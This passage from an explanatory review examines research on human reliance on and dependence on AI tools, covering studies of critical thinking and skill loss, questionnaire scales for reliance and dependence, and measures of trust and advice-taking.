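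Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each rating was related to reported critical thinking, holding the other ratings constant. Higher confidence in AI was associated with less reported critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 per point). Participants' higher confidence in their own ability to do the task (+0.26) or evaluate the output (+0.31) was associated with more.

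The coefficients are in log odds. Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task. Under the model, that chance would be about 43% if her confidence in AI were one point higher, or about 66% if her confidence in herself were one point higher instead.

Effort followed a similar pattern. People reported less effort when they were more confident in AI for every activity except problem-solving, where the association was too weak to rule out chance. They reported more effort for problem-solving and evaluation when they were more confident in themselves. These associations were modest. For evaluation, each extra point of confidence in AI was associated with an effort rating 0.23 points lower on the five-point scale, and each extra point of self-confidence with a rating 0.10 points higher.

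A worker who knows a subject well may notice problems that a novice would miss, which would explain why self-confidence is associated with more critical thinking. One participant said it was hard to tell whether an answer was right when he didn't know the topic. But people who rate their own abilities highly may also be more likely to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that self-confidence may not match expertise and that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

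People may also have less confidence in AI for tasks it does badly, and these tasks need more scrutiny. Lee and colleagues didn't assess whether the AI's output was right, so less critical thinking in their data doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance.

Participants' general trust in AI had almost no association with whether they reported critical thinking (−0.01) once the statistical model included their confidence in AI for the specific task. This supports asking about specific tasks.

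### Why less effort does not mean less ability

People who put less effort into a task when they use AI may be just as able to do it without AI. Lee and colleagues list several ways to interpret a report that critical thinking took less effort with AI. People may have done as much thinking as before with better support, handed some of it over to AI, or done less of it. They may also have confused the effort of critical thinking with the effort of the work as a whole. The researchers saw signs of this confusion, particularly when participants were happy with what AI had produced.

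All of these concern effort on a task already completed. To conclude that ability has declined, researchers would also have to show that the person now does worse without AI. Reduced effort could plausibly lead to such a decline. In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when machines take over routine work, operators lose the practice they need for the rare occasions when they must step in. Lee and colleagues cite this argument and warn that AI could lead to "diminished skill for independent problem-solving", but they did not test anyone's skill.

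Some of their participants used AI in ways that could build skill. One programmer made sure he understood ChatGPT's solution so he could do it himself next time. Another participant studied ChatGPT's corrections to an email and said that his later emails needed fewer. Both might also have reported that AI saved them effort.

Michael Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that frequent users of AI tools had lower critical thinking scores (r = −.68). The two measures share nearly half their variation, which is a very strong relation for a survey. But Gerlich surveyed people only once, so he couldn't observe anyone's thinking getting worse. People who dislike demanding mental work may turn to AI more often, and younger participants both used AI more and scored lower. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, note that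 the results of this survey and the one by Lee and colleagues may not capture AI's causal effects.

### Experiments on learning a new skill

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for making a program do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and half to work without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI, with questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

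The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, which is about 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = .01), about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, although everyone in the AI group finished the second task and four people in the other group did not.

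How people used the assistant may have mattered. The seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. More capable or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

None of the programmers knew Trio at the start, and those with AI learned less about it than they would have without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described this as "a statistically significant decrease in mastery", which readers could mistake for the loss of a skill the programmers already had.

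The programmers also rated how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. Those without AI gave higher ratings on average, and they also scored higher on the quiz. This gives some support to self-reports in surveys, but the programmers gave their ratings after the quiz, when they had just found out which questions they could answer. Workers who fill in surveys have usually had no such test. Agreement between group averages also doesn't show that individuals who learned little knew it.

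In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) measured people's performance on logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI. The researchers varied the cost of asking AI for help, and participants asked more often when it cost less. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, and predictions based on their performance with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. People who had reasoned more for themselves while AI was available gained more ability.

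Wu and colleagues controlled the price of help, but participants decided whether to ask for it. People who were struggling had more reason to ask, and would probably have done worse later even without help. The researchers measured ability at the start, so they can account for much of this, but people who asked for help could still have differed in motivation from those who didn't.

AI can also raise performance without teaching people much. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped nontechnical consultants do data science. The consultants could not maintain the improvement without AI, which the researchers compared to an "exoskeleton".

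People who learn less with AI than they would have without it may still be right to report progress. Suppose two groups of trainees both score 50 on a test taken without AI. When they are tested again after three months, those who have worked without AI score 70 and those who have worked with it score 60. If a survey asks the AI group whether their skills have improved, they can all truthfully answer yes, but they can't know that they would have gained ten more points without AI. This is one reason AI could still be harming learning even though 45% of American users said it had improved their problem-solving.

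### Endoscopists after the introduction of AI

Experienced workers can lose a skill they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, while still performing some examinations without it. The system recognises images and is not generative AI, but the study is one of the few that measured experienced professionals' unaided performance before and after they began working with AI.

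The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could have been much smaller or larger.

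If patients had been equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors would have missed about a fifth of the cases they used to catch. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the system. The later patients may have been healthier in ways the researchers didn't measure, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may have saved their full attention for examinations with AI, or become used to waiting for its marks, without losing any ability to recognise an adenoma.

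The study also can't show whether the change lasted, because the doctors were still using AI regularly and nobody tested them again after a period without it. If their rate would recover within a few weeks without AI, "loss of habit" would be a better description than "loss of skill".

A survey would probably have missed a change like this. A doctor who goes from finding adenomas in 28 of 100 patients to finding them in 22 has six fewer findings, spread over weeks of work, and no immediate way of knowing about the growths she overlooks. If King's College London had asked her whether AI was affecting her abilities, she could have sincerely answered that it made no difference.

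### Misjudging one's own performance

People can misjudge even the work they have just done. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

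Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that developers may get distracted while they wait for AI to write code. Waiting may also feel less like work than typing does, which would help explain why the developers didn't notice the extra time.

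The 19% applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their projects unusually well. METR began a second experiment later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial appeared to be 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. The remaining tasks were therefore probably the ones AI helped with least. Tools have since improved, so neither set of results describes current speeds. The original trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

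*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared people's test scores with their own estimates. In the first study, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had answered such questions without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, produced similar results.

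Neither METR nor Fernandes and colleagues tested whether anyone had lost a skill. Their participants judged how fast or how well they had just worked with AI. That should be easier than judging how an ability has changed over a year, because the work was recent and an accurate answer existed. Someone who overestimates what they achieve with AI might also overestimate what they could achieve without it, but these studies do not establish this. People could also report a loss that hasn't happened. For example, someone who has read many articles about AI damaging the brain may blame ChatGPT for an ordinary bad week.

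### What a survey would need to show a decline

The studies with tests answer different questions, and most lack at least one thing needed to show that AI has caused a decline.

| Study | Earlier measurement of skill | Task without AI | Comparison group | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Not needed, as nobody knew Trio | Yes | Yes, chosen at random | Failure to learn |
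| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, as people chose whether to use AI | Failure to learn |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of an existing skill, over three months |
| METR's 2025 trial | No | Yes, for tasks assigned to it | Yes, tasks chosen at random | Self-assessment of speed |
| Fernandes and colleagues | No | No | Earlier test-takers without AI | Self-assessment of scores |
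| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No | Perceived effort |

None of them tests lasting loss, which would require another measurement after a period without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) is similarly cautious about the wider research. Experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve immediate performance while later performance without it stays flat or falls, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people use AI. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. It argues that existing records mostly capture how people use the skills they have, and contain much less information about how they acquire new ones.

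A survey could support a claim of decline if it included tests. For example, an insurance company could ask 400 claims assessors to judge sample claims without AI in January. It could then give a randomly chosen half of them access to a chatbot and test everyone again in July, also without AI. If the average score fell from 70 to 65 in the chatbot group and from 70 to 68 in the other group, the two-point fall in the other group must have another cause, such as harder claims in July. The chatbot would account for the other three points lost by the chatbot group. A third test, after two months in which nobody used AI, would show whether the loss lasted.

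Researchers can't replace a first test in January by asking people in July to remember how skilled they were then. People who believe that AI weakens the mind may remember being sharper than they were. Comparing people who use AI with people who avoid it is also risky, because the two groups probably differed in age, work and interests before either had heard of ChatGPT.

The company could use the test scores to check how well a survey question detects loss of skill. In July, it would ask the assessors whether their ability to judge claims without AI had improved, stayed the same or worsened, and compare each answer with that person's change in score. If those who reported a decline had lost eight points on average and the rest two, the question would be a useful warning sign. If both groups had lost five, the company could learn from the answers what people believe about AI, but not who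 had lost skill.

Keeping AI out of the tests can be difficult. In an early pilot for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway. In the next pilot they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still used it. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. If an online survey adds a short "unaided" test without supervision, some people's scores may therefore reflect help from a chatbot.

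Existing records can sometimes replace a new test. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked their records on the site, where nobody prevents them from using AI, to the entry lists of two international programming contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The Codeforces records begin years before ChatGPT, and people must qualify for the contests without its help. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who let it do the practice for them. Both groups can submit equally good work on the website, so nobody could tell from their AI-assisted work alone who had learned to program.

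## Questionnaire scales for reliance and dependence

The answer to a single survey question depends heavily on its wording, so psychologists often combine several questions into a scale, where the quirks of individual questions partly cancel out. Researchers have recently built scales for reliance on generative AI, with questions about what people do with its output. Others have built scales for dependence, with questions about matters such as unease without AI or difficulty stopping.

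### How researchers build a scale

*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents the AIDep-22, a 22-item scale for dependence. Hossain and Nawmi's GenAI Reliance Types Scale has 20 items on how students use AI in academic writing.

Researchers first define what they want to measure. Wu and colleagues defined AI dependence as a persistent pattern of excessive reliance on AI for academic work. They divided it into emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to get tasks done), cognitive dependence (leaving the thinking to AI) and loss of control. This step matters because later statistical analysis can show which items belong together but not whether the definition left something out.

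Next, researchers write more items than they need. Wu and colleagues wrote 26, adapting some from questionnaires about smartphones. They turned items about feeling nervous without a phone into "I would feel anxious and frustrated if I couldn't use AI for my studies".

Experts then review the items. Wu and colleagues asked five specialists to rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and flagged any item that fewer than four of them (80%) rated 3 or 4. They dropped four items that overlapped with others and reworded five. They then tested the questionnaire on 30 students and briefly interviewed them about how they understood each item.

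Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items that vary together, starting from the correlations between all pairs of items. Suppose students who feel uneasy without AI also tend to find it calming, and those who can't stop using it tend to have failed to cut down. If answers to the first pair of items are only weakly correlated with answers to the second, the analysis will summarise the four items as two factors. A factor is an unobserved quantity that could explain why answers go together, and an item's loading measures how strongly it is related to the factor. The researchers name the factors, so "loss of control" is their interpretation of what a group of items has in common.

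Wu and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers of 400 students, without specifying in advance which items belonged together. It produced four factors, which matched the four parts of their definition and together accounted for 63% of the variation in the answers. A single factor accounted for only about 27%.

A grouping of items found in one sample may partly reflect chance, so researchers test it on new data. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the grouping beforehand and measure how closely it reproduces the correlations in the new answers. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), is best at 1, and many researchers want it to be at least .90. Another, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), is best at 0, and many accept values up to .08. In a second sample of 400 students, Wu and colleagues obtained a CFI of .994 and an RMSEA of .018,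 a very close fit. Both samples came from the same university in Southwest China, so the grouping may not hold elsewhere.

Finally, researchers test whether the scale works the same way for different groups, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose men and women feel equally uneasy without AI, but men are less willing to admit it. An item about unease would then make women look more dependent. Researchers check whether the items form the same factors in each group, whether the items have the same loadings in each group, and whether people from different groups who are at the same level of a factor give the same answers on average.

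Hossain and Nawmi's scale met all three conditions in comparisons of women with men, first-generation college students with other students, and science and technology students with the rest. The test can detect bias in individual items, but not bias that affects every item of a factor equally. If men understated their dependence equally on every item, the scale would still pass, but men would look less dependent than they are.

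### Cronbach's alpha

The formula for Cronbach's alpha is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people's scores differ. If answers to the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

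For example, Hossain and Nawmi use four items, such as accepting AI output by default, to measure dependent reliance. The item variances are about 3.06, 3.17, 3.20 and 2.79, which add up to 12.2. The variance of the students' total scores is about 36. Cronbach's alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 12.2/36), or .88.

Alpha also rises with the number of items, even when they are only loosely related. The AIDep-22 has an alpha of .87 for all 22 items, almost the same as the .88 for the four items on dependent reliance. These alphas imply an average correlation between items of only about .23 for the 22 items, compared with .65 for the four. The AIDep-22's factors correlate with each other at .21 to .26, so none accounts for more than 7% of the variation in another. A student's emotional dependence therefore predicts loss of control poorly, and a single total score does not show the difference between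 the two.

A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures behaviour. Students may answer items about checking according to how careful they believe they are, which makes their answers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Reliability only limits how strongly a scale can correlate with another measure. A scale with a reliability of .88 could correlate at up to about .94 (the square root of .88) with a perfect record of behaviour, but the correlation could also be zero.

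Respondents who give the same answer to every question can also make a scale look more consistent. Hossain and Nawmi flagged 28 of their 382 students for long runs of identical answers, including four who gave the same answer throughout the survey. Excluding the flagged students lowered the reliability of the factors by at most .033, so careless answering explains little of the consistency here.

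People's ratings of their own AI literacy, meaning their knowledge about AI and skill in using it, can be a poor guide to how they perform on a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The average correlation between the ratings and the test scores was .055 (95% confidence interval −.05 to .16). All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires may match test scores more closely.

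### Four kinds of use in problem-solving

Many experiments measure reliance by whether people accept right or wrong advice. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, wanted a measure for tasks without clear right answers. They surveyed first- and second-year students at a university in Singapore just after they finished a group activity using AI. In one activity, students coded and designed a game with a 3D maze, and in the other they drafted a policy.

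The researchers wrote items about three stages of the work: identifying the problem, exploring information and producing a solution. The items also covered whether students relied on AI, on themselves or on their peers. An exploratory analysis of 800 responses from the maze activity produced four factors:

- **Reflective use:** revising prompts, reading the answers critically and using AI to improve one's own draft.
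- **Cautious use:** looking out for errors and sometimes discarding what AI produced.
- **Thoughtless use:** copying the task description into the chatbot, or pasting its output into the solution without major changes.
- **Collaborative use:** discussing AI output with group members and helping one another find mistakes.

Hou and colleagues confirmed the four factors with the remaining 730 responses from the maze activity and with 1,173 from the policy activity. The fit was adequate in both samples. Alpha for the whole scale was .84, though according to Hossain and Nawmi the lowest alpha for a single factor was .65.

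Students reported both more reflective use and more thoughtless use in the maze activity than in the policy activity. If these were opposite ends of one dimension, one should fall as the other rises. Perhaps students used AI more for coding, which gave them more chances both to refine a prompt and to paste in an answer. Because responses differed between the tasks, a student's score also describes how they worked on that occasion, and may not describe how they generally use AI.

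Hou and colleagues compared some of the answers with behaviour by reading the chat histories of high-scoring groups. The researchers can use these histories to confirm that students who admitted to copying the task description did copy it. To find students who copied it but denied doing so, they would also need to read the histories of low scorers. Hou and colleagues say the scale may not adequately capture cautious use.

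Thoughtless use also differs from overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. A student who pastes in correct code without reading it has been thoughtless but hasn't overrelied on AI, while one who reads the code carefully and misses a mistake has overrelied but would probably score high on reflective use.

### Five factors in academic writing

Hou and colleagues derived their factors from the data and then named them. Hossain and Nawmi instead used theories of learning and writing to predict four types of reliance. Strategic reliance means planning how to use AI and evaluating what it produces. Instrumental reliance means using it for limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dependent reliance means handing over much of the work and accepting the results uncritically. Dialogic reliance means developing ideas in conversation with the chatbot.

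The questionnaire began with 25 items, five of which were dropped after three experts reviewed them. At a racially diverse public university in the United States, 382 undergraduates rated the remaining 20 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The analysis supported five factors, because strategic reliance split into two.

| Factor | Part of a sample item | Average score | Reliability (omega) |
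|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | "I set clear objectives" | 3.54 | .75 |
| Critical evaluation | "I verify facts" | 5.11 | .85 |
| Instrumental reliance | "rephrase or clarify complex sentences" | 3.92 | .88 |
| Dependent reliance | "I rarely question the accuracy" | 2.64 | .88 |
| Dialogic reliance | "brainstorming partners" | 4.29 | .86 |

Omega resembles alpha but allows items to differ in how closely they relate to the factor. Omega was lowest for deliberate use because of one item about avoiding AI unless it fits a planned objective. That item's loading was .25, so the factor accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers to it. A student who avoids AI altogether might agree with the item without planning anything. Hossain and Nawmi recommend rewording or replacing it.

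Hossain and Nawmi compared six ways of grouping the items. A single factor fitted worst, with a CFI of .648. The four predicted types fitted better but still poorly, with a CFI of .795. Only the five-factor grouping met the usual standards, with a CFI of .916 and an RMSEA of .079, just within the limit of .08. Because they compared all six groupings in the same sample, the five factors still need to be confirmed with new students.

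The poor fit of a single factor is evidence against measuring reliance on a single scale from "too little" to "too much". The correlation of only −.09 between critical evaluation and dependent reliance is stronger evidence. Each factor accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other, even though critical evaluation includes verifying facts and dependent reliance includes rarely questioning accuracy.

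Opposites would have a correlation close to −1, so this near-zero correlation doesn't support Hossain and Nawmi's interpretation that the two are theoretical opposites. A history student, for example, might verify every date in an AI draft and still feel unable to begin an essay without one. Another student might hardly use AI, and so have little to verify and little to depend on. A trust ladder has no suitable option for either student.

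Differences in how much students use AI may hide a stronger negative correlation between critical evaluation and dependent reliance. Students who rarely use AI have little reason to agree that they verify its facts or that they accept its output, so they may score low on both factors, which pushes the correlation upwards. A rough adjustment based on the published correlations gives about −.38 among students with the same score for dialogic reliance and about −.29 among those with the same score for instrumental reliance. Neither score is a pure measure of how much students use AI, but the results suggest that those who evaluate its output more tend to be somewhat less dependent. Even −.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation, far too little to treat critical evaluation and dependent reliance as opposite ends of one scale.

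Students rated themselves much higher on critical evaluation than on dependent reliance, and only 17 of the 382 had dependent reliance as their highest score. They may really be careful, or they may have known which answers sounded better. The survey's other measures can't show which is true, because they are also self-reports. For example, strategic reliance correlated with AI literacy (r = .61), but the students rated their own literacy.

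### What the interviews add

Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 of the students, for 46 minutes on average. They chose students with high, middling and low scores, and compared each student's account of using AI with the behaviour described in the items. The accounts broadly matched the five factors. One student, for instance, expected AI to be wrong and went back to the textbook to disprove it.

Interviews can uncover reasons that a rating doesn't record. One student had limited their use of AI after a disputed accusation of cheating. On the questionnaire, this restraint could look the same as a deliberate learning strategy. All 14 interviewees described several kinds of reliance, depending on the task, so Hossain and Nawmi advise against using the scores to sort students into categories.

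Seven students described dependent reliance, all as a past habit. One had used AI for almost all her assignments until she realised she wasn't learning anything. Students may learn to rely on AI less, or they may find it easier to admit to a habit when they can say they have given it up. Hossain and Nawmi acknowledge that students' scores for dependent reliance may be too low for this reason.

The interviews can't show that the questionnaire answers were accurate, because both come from the same people. A student who exaggerates how much she checks on a form can exaggerate it again in conversation, and the two accounts will match. The interviewers also told students which type of reliance the survey had assigned them and asked whether it fit how they saw themselves. Some may have agreed out of politeness, or remembered examples that fitted the label. Hossain and Nawmi recommend comparing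 the scores with records of students' exchanges with AI.

### Scales for dependence

Hossain and Nawmi's "dependent reliance" factor mostly measures behavior, such as using AI suggestions with little revision. But one of its four items is about feeling uneasy when starting to write without AI, which is closer to dependence. Dependence scales mainly measure such feelings and the loss of control that may accompany them. Verí argues that researchers should measure trust, reliance and dependency separately.

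Goh (2025) developed the Generative AI Dependency Scale in a master's thesis, *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, with 1,223 participants from the United States and Singapore. The later journal version, written with Andree Hartanto and Nadyanna Majeed, covers six studies and 1,333 participants. The scale has three factors: cognitive preoccupation (AI occupying a person's thoughts), negative consequences, and withdrawal (discomfort when going without it). It showed measurement invariance across sexes and cultures.

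Verí reports an alpha of .92 to .93 for Goh's scale. When people took the questionnaire twice, the intraclass correlation between their scores was .87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The answers therefore don't depend mainly on the mood of the day, but they could still be inaccurate, because people can hold a mistaken view of themselves for months. Goh found that people with higher scores tended to be lonelier, to procrastinate more and to have lower task performance. These associations could arise in several ways. For example, lonely people may turn to a chatbot for company, or people who struggle at work may need more help from it.

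Wu and colleagues' AIDep-22 is specifically about studying. One of its loss-of-control items begins "I have tried to reduce my use of AI" and adds that this never worked for long. Students with higher total scores reported using AI for more purposes (r = .48) and more often (r = .37), but the correlation with how long they used it was only .12. Wu and colleagues call these behavioural indicators, but they were self-reported.

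The scores are hard to reconcile with how often students used AI. Students rated each item from 1 to 5, and Wu and colleagues classified an average of 3.50 or more as high dependence. Across both samples, the mean was 3.94 and the standard deviation 0.39. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, almost nine in ten students were highly dependent by this definition. Even for loss of control, the average was 3.87. Yet 74% of students used AI only one to four times a week, and 11% used it rarely or never.

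It seems unlikely that so many occasional users had lost control of their use. Students may have tended to agree with the statements, and agreeing with any of the 22 raises the score. The lowest average among all 800 students was 2.41, although someone who never used AI could reasonably have disagreed with nearly every statement. Wu and colleagues also set the cut-off by dividing up the range of possible scores, without comparing it with evidence of who was suffering harm.

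### Ordinary heavy use or a disorder

Psychologists Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the whole approach. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, they question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists, because there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or become unable to function normally. An article about the paper in the Romanian newspaper Bursa, *Study* (2025), went further with its headline, "AI chatbots are not addictive", but a lack of good evidence for an addiction doesn't show that nobody could develop one.

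The wording of some scales supports the objection. A dependence scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu includes the item "I use GAI [generative AI] more frequently" and another about intending to use it more to improve performance. An office worker whose employer has just introduced a chatbot could agree with both without being dependent on it. The AIDep-22 counts relying on AI to learn more efficiently and finding it pleasant to interact with as signs of dependence, but students could say much the same about any helpful study resource.

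Items about distress taken from questionnaires about other technologies are also ambiguous, because people with different problems could give the same answer. A translator may feel anxious and frustrated when her AI tool stops working because she has a deadline that evening. She would feel the same if her internet connection failed, and the feeling would end once she delivered the work. Someone who feels irritable without a chatbot during a holiday, with nothing to finish, may have a different problem.

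Researchers who build these scales can reply that they don't treat frequent use alone as dependence. Wu and colleagues include loss of control to separate students who use AI intensively for a project from those who can't stop when they want to. Goh's scale has a factor for negative consequences, the evidence that critics find lacking. A pattern of use can also cause trouble without being a clinical addiction. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, for instance, Kong, Dong and colleagues study "problematic use" among students. If researchers dismissed every report of lost control as ordinary use, people with real difficulties might not get help.

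This reply is convincing for items about harm to work and relationships or failed attempts to stop. It is weaker for total scores, because students can raise their AIDep-22 total by agreeing with the items about efficiency and pleasure. Goh's scale correlates with an existing AI addiction scale, but this is unlikely to persuade critics who doubt that such scales measure addiction.

Better evidence would come from outside the questionnaires. Clinicians who didn't know the scores could interview high and low scorers about missed work, neglected relationships and attempts to cut down. Researchers could also ask both groups to go without AI for two weeks, and record who managed it and how their work changed. If most high scorers coped well but worked more slowly, a high score would be a sign of heavy or convenient use. If they repeatedly went back to AI despite wanting to abstain, or neglected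 other parts of their lives to use it, the case for calling it dependence would be much stronger.

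## Trust questionnaires compared with how people take AI advice

Trust scales are easier to compare with behaviour than dependence scales are, because researchers can run experiments in which people solve problems with an AI system's help. They ask participants how much they trust the system and record whether they take its advice. In several experiments, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more. But trust scores left much of the difference in behaviour unexplained, and some people followed assistants they rated as unreliable.

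### The Jian scale and its short form

The trust scale that AI researchers use most dates from 2000, when Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury developed it for automated systems. Seven of its twelve items express trust and five express distrust. In a version for a computer that gives advice, printed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the trust items include "I am confident in the automated decision aid" and the distrust items include "I am wary of the automated decision aid".

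Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were strongly negatively correlated, so they treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Some researchers therefore reverse the answers to the distrust items and average all twelve items. On a scale from 1 to 7, a lawyer who finds a chatbot dependable for summaries but is wary of the court cases it cites might answer 6 to every item. Her distrust answers become 2s after the reversal, and her average is 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 to every item gets almost the same average, 4.0.

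*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) retested the scale with 1,485 participants, who rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems after watching interactions with them. A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The researchers argue for measuring the two separately because distrust may be more than a lack of trust. The wording of the items could also explain part of the split. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree with both trust and distrust items, which weakens the negative correlation between the two sets even if they measure a single attitude.

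Twelve items are too many if researchers want to ask about trust repeatedly, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) developed a three-item version in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two studies, they found that the short form predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system in much the same way as the full scale. But intentions are self-reported, and someone who intends to rely on a chatbot for tax advice may notice an odd figure and call an accountant instead.

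Some of the items describe the machine more than the respondent's attitude to it. For example, "The automated decision aid is reliable" is a judgement of trustworthiness. According to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, most validated scales don't distinguish trustworthiness from trust, and a patient may consider an AI tool untrustworthy but still decide to follow its advice.

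### Measuring what people do with advice

To measure reliance, researchers often ask participants to answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. If the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a man thinks a house is worth £200,000, an AI system values it at £300,000, and he settles on £250,000. The weight of advice is his £50,000 shift divided by the £100,000 gap between his first estimate and the advice, or 0.5. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely. If his first estimate had been £300,000, the advice would have matched it, and the formula would divide by zero.

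The weight of advice measures reliance, but not whether relying was a mistake. He moved too far towards the advice if the house is worth £210,000, but not far enough if it is worth £290,000.

If people choose between options, researchers can use three other measures:

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / initial answers that differed from the advice

overreliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

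underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Researchers differ on which wrong AI answers to count when they measure overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts all of them. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only those where the person had first given a different answer from the AI's. Suppose an AI gives a student 20 wrong answers. In 12 cases she had already given the same wrong answer and keeps it, and in two of the other eight she switches to the AI's answer. Her overreliance is 70% (14 of 20) by the first method and 25% (2 of 8) by the second. The first method includes mistakes she would have made without AI.

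In an example of the second method, Nadia and Tom both rate their trust in an AI system at 7 out of 10. Each answers a series of two-option questions and disagrees with the AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on 12 of those and wrong on eight.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Right advice accepted | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
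| Switch rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Overreliance | 12.5% | 75% |
| Underreliance | 25% | 67% |

Nadia and Tom trust the AI equally and switch to its answer equally often, but Nadia gets 16 of 20 answers right and Tom gets six. She is better at telling good advice from bad, which neither the trust score nor the switch rate measures.

### Trust ratings before each decision

In Srinivasan and Thomason's first study, 60 people with university degrees answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

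The researchers compared each rating with what participants did the next time they disagreed with the AI. Higher trust correlated with a higher switch rate (.80 to .95 across three versions of the task), more overreliance (.50 to .78) and less underreliance (−.74 to −.90).

These correlations are so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch in 40% of cases when their trust is 3, 45% when it is 4, and so on up to 60% when it is 7. The correlation between trust and the switch rate is then 1. But if each rating is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only .14, and trust accounts for 2% of the variation in whether people switch.

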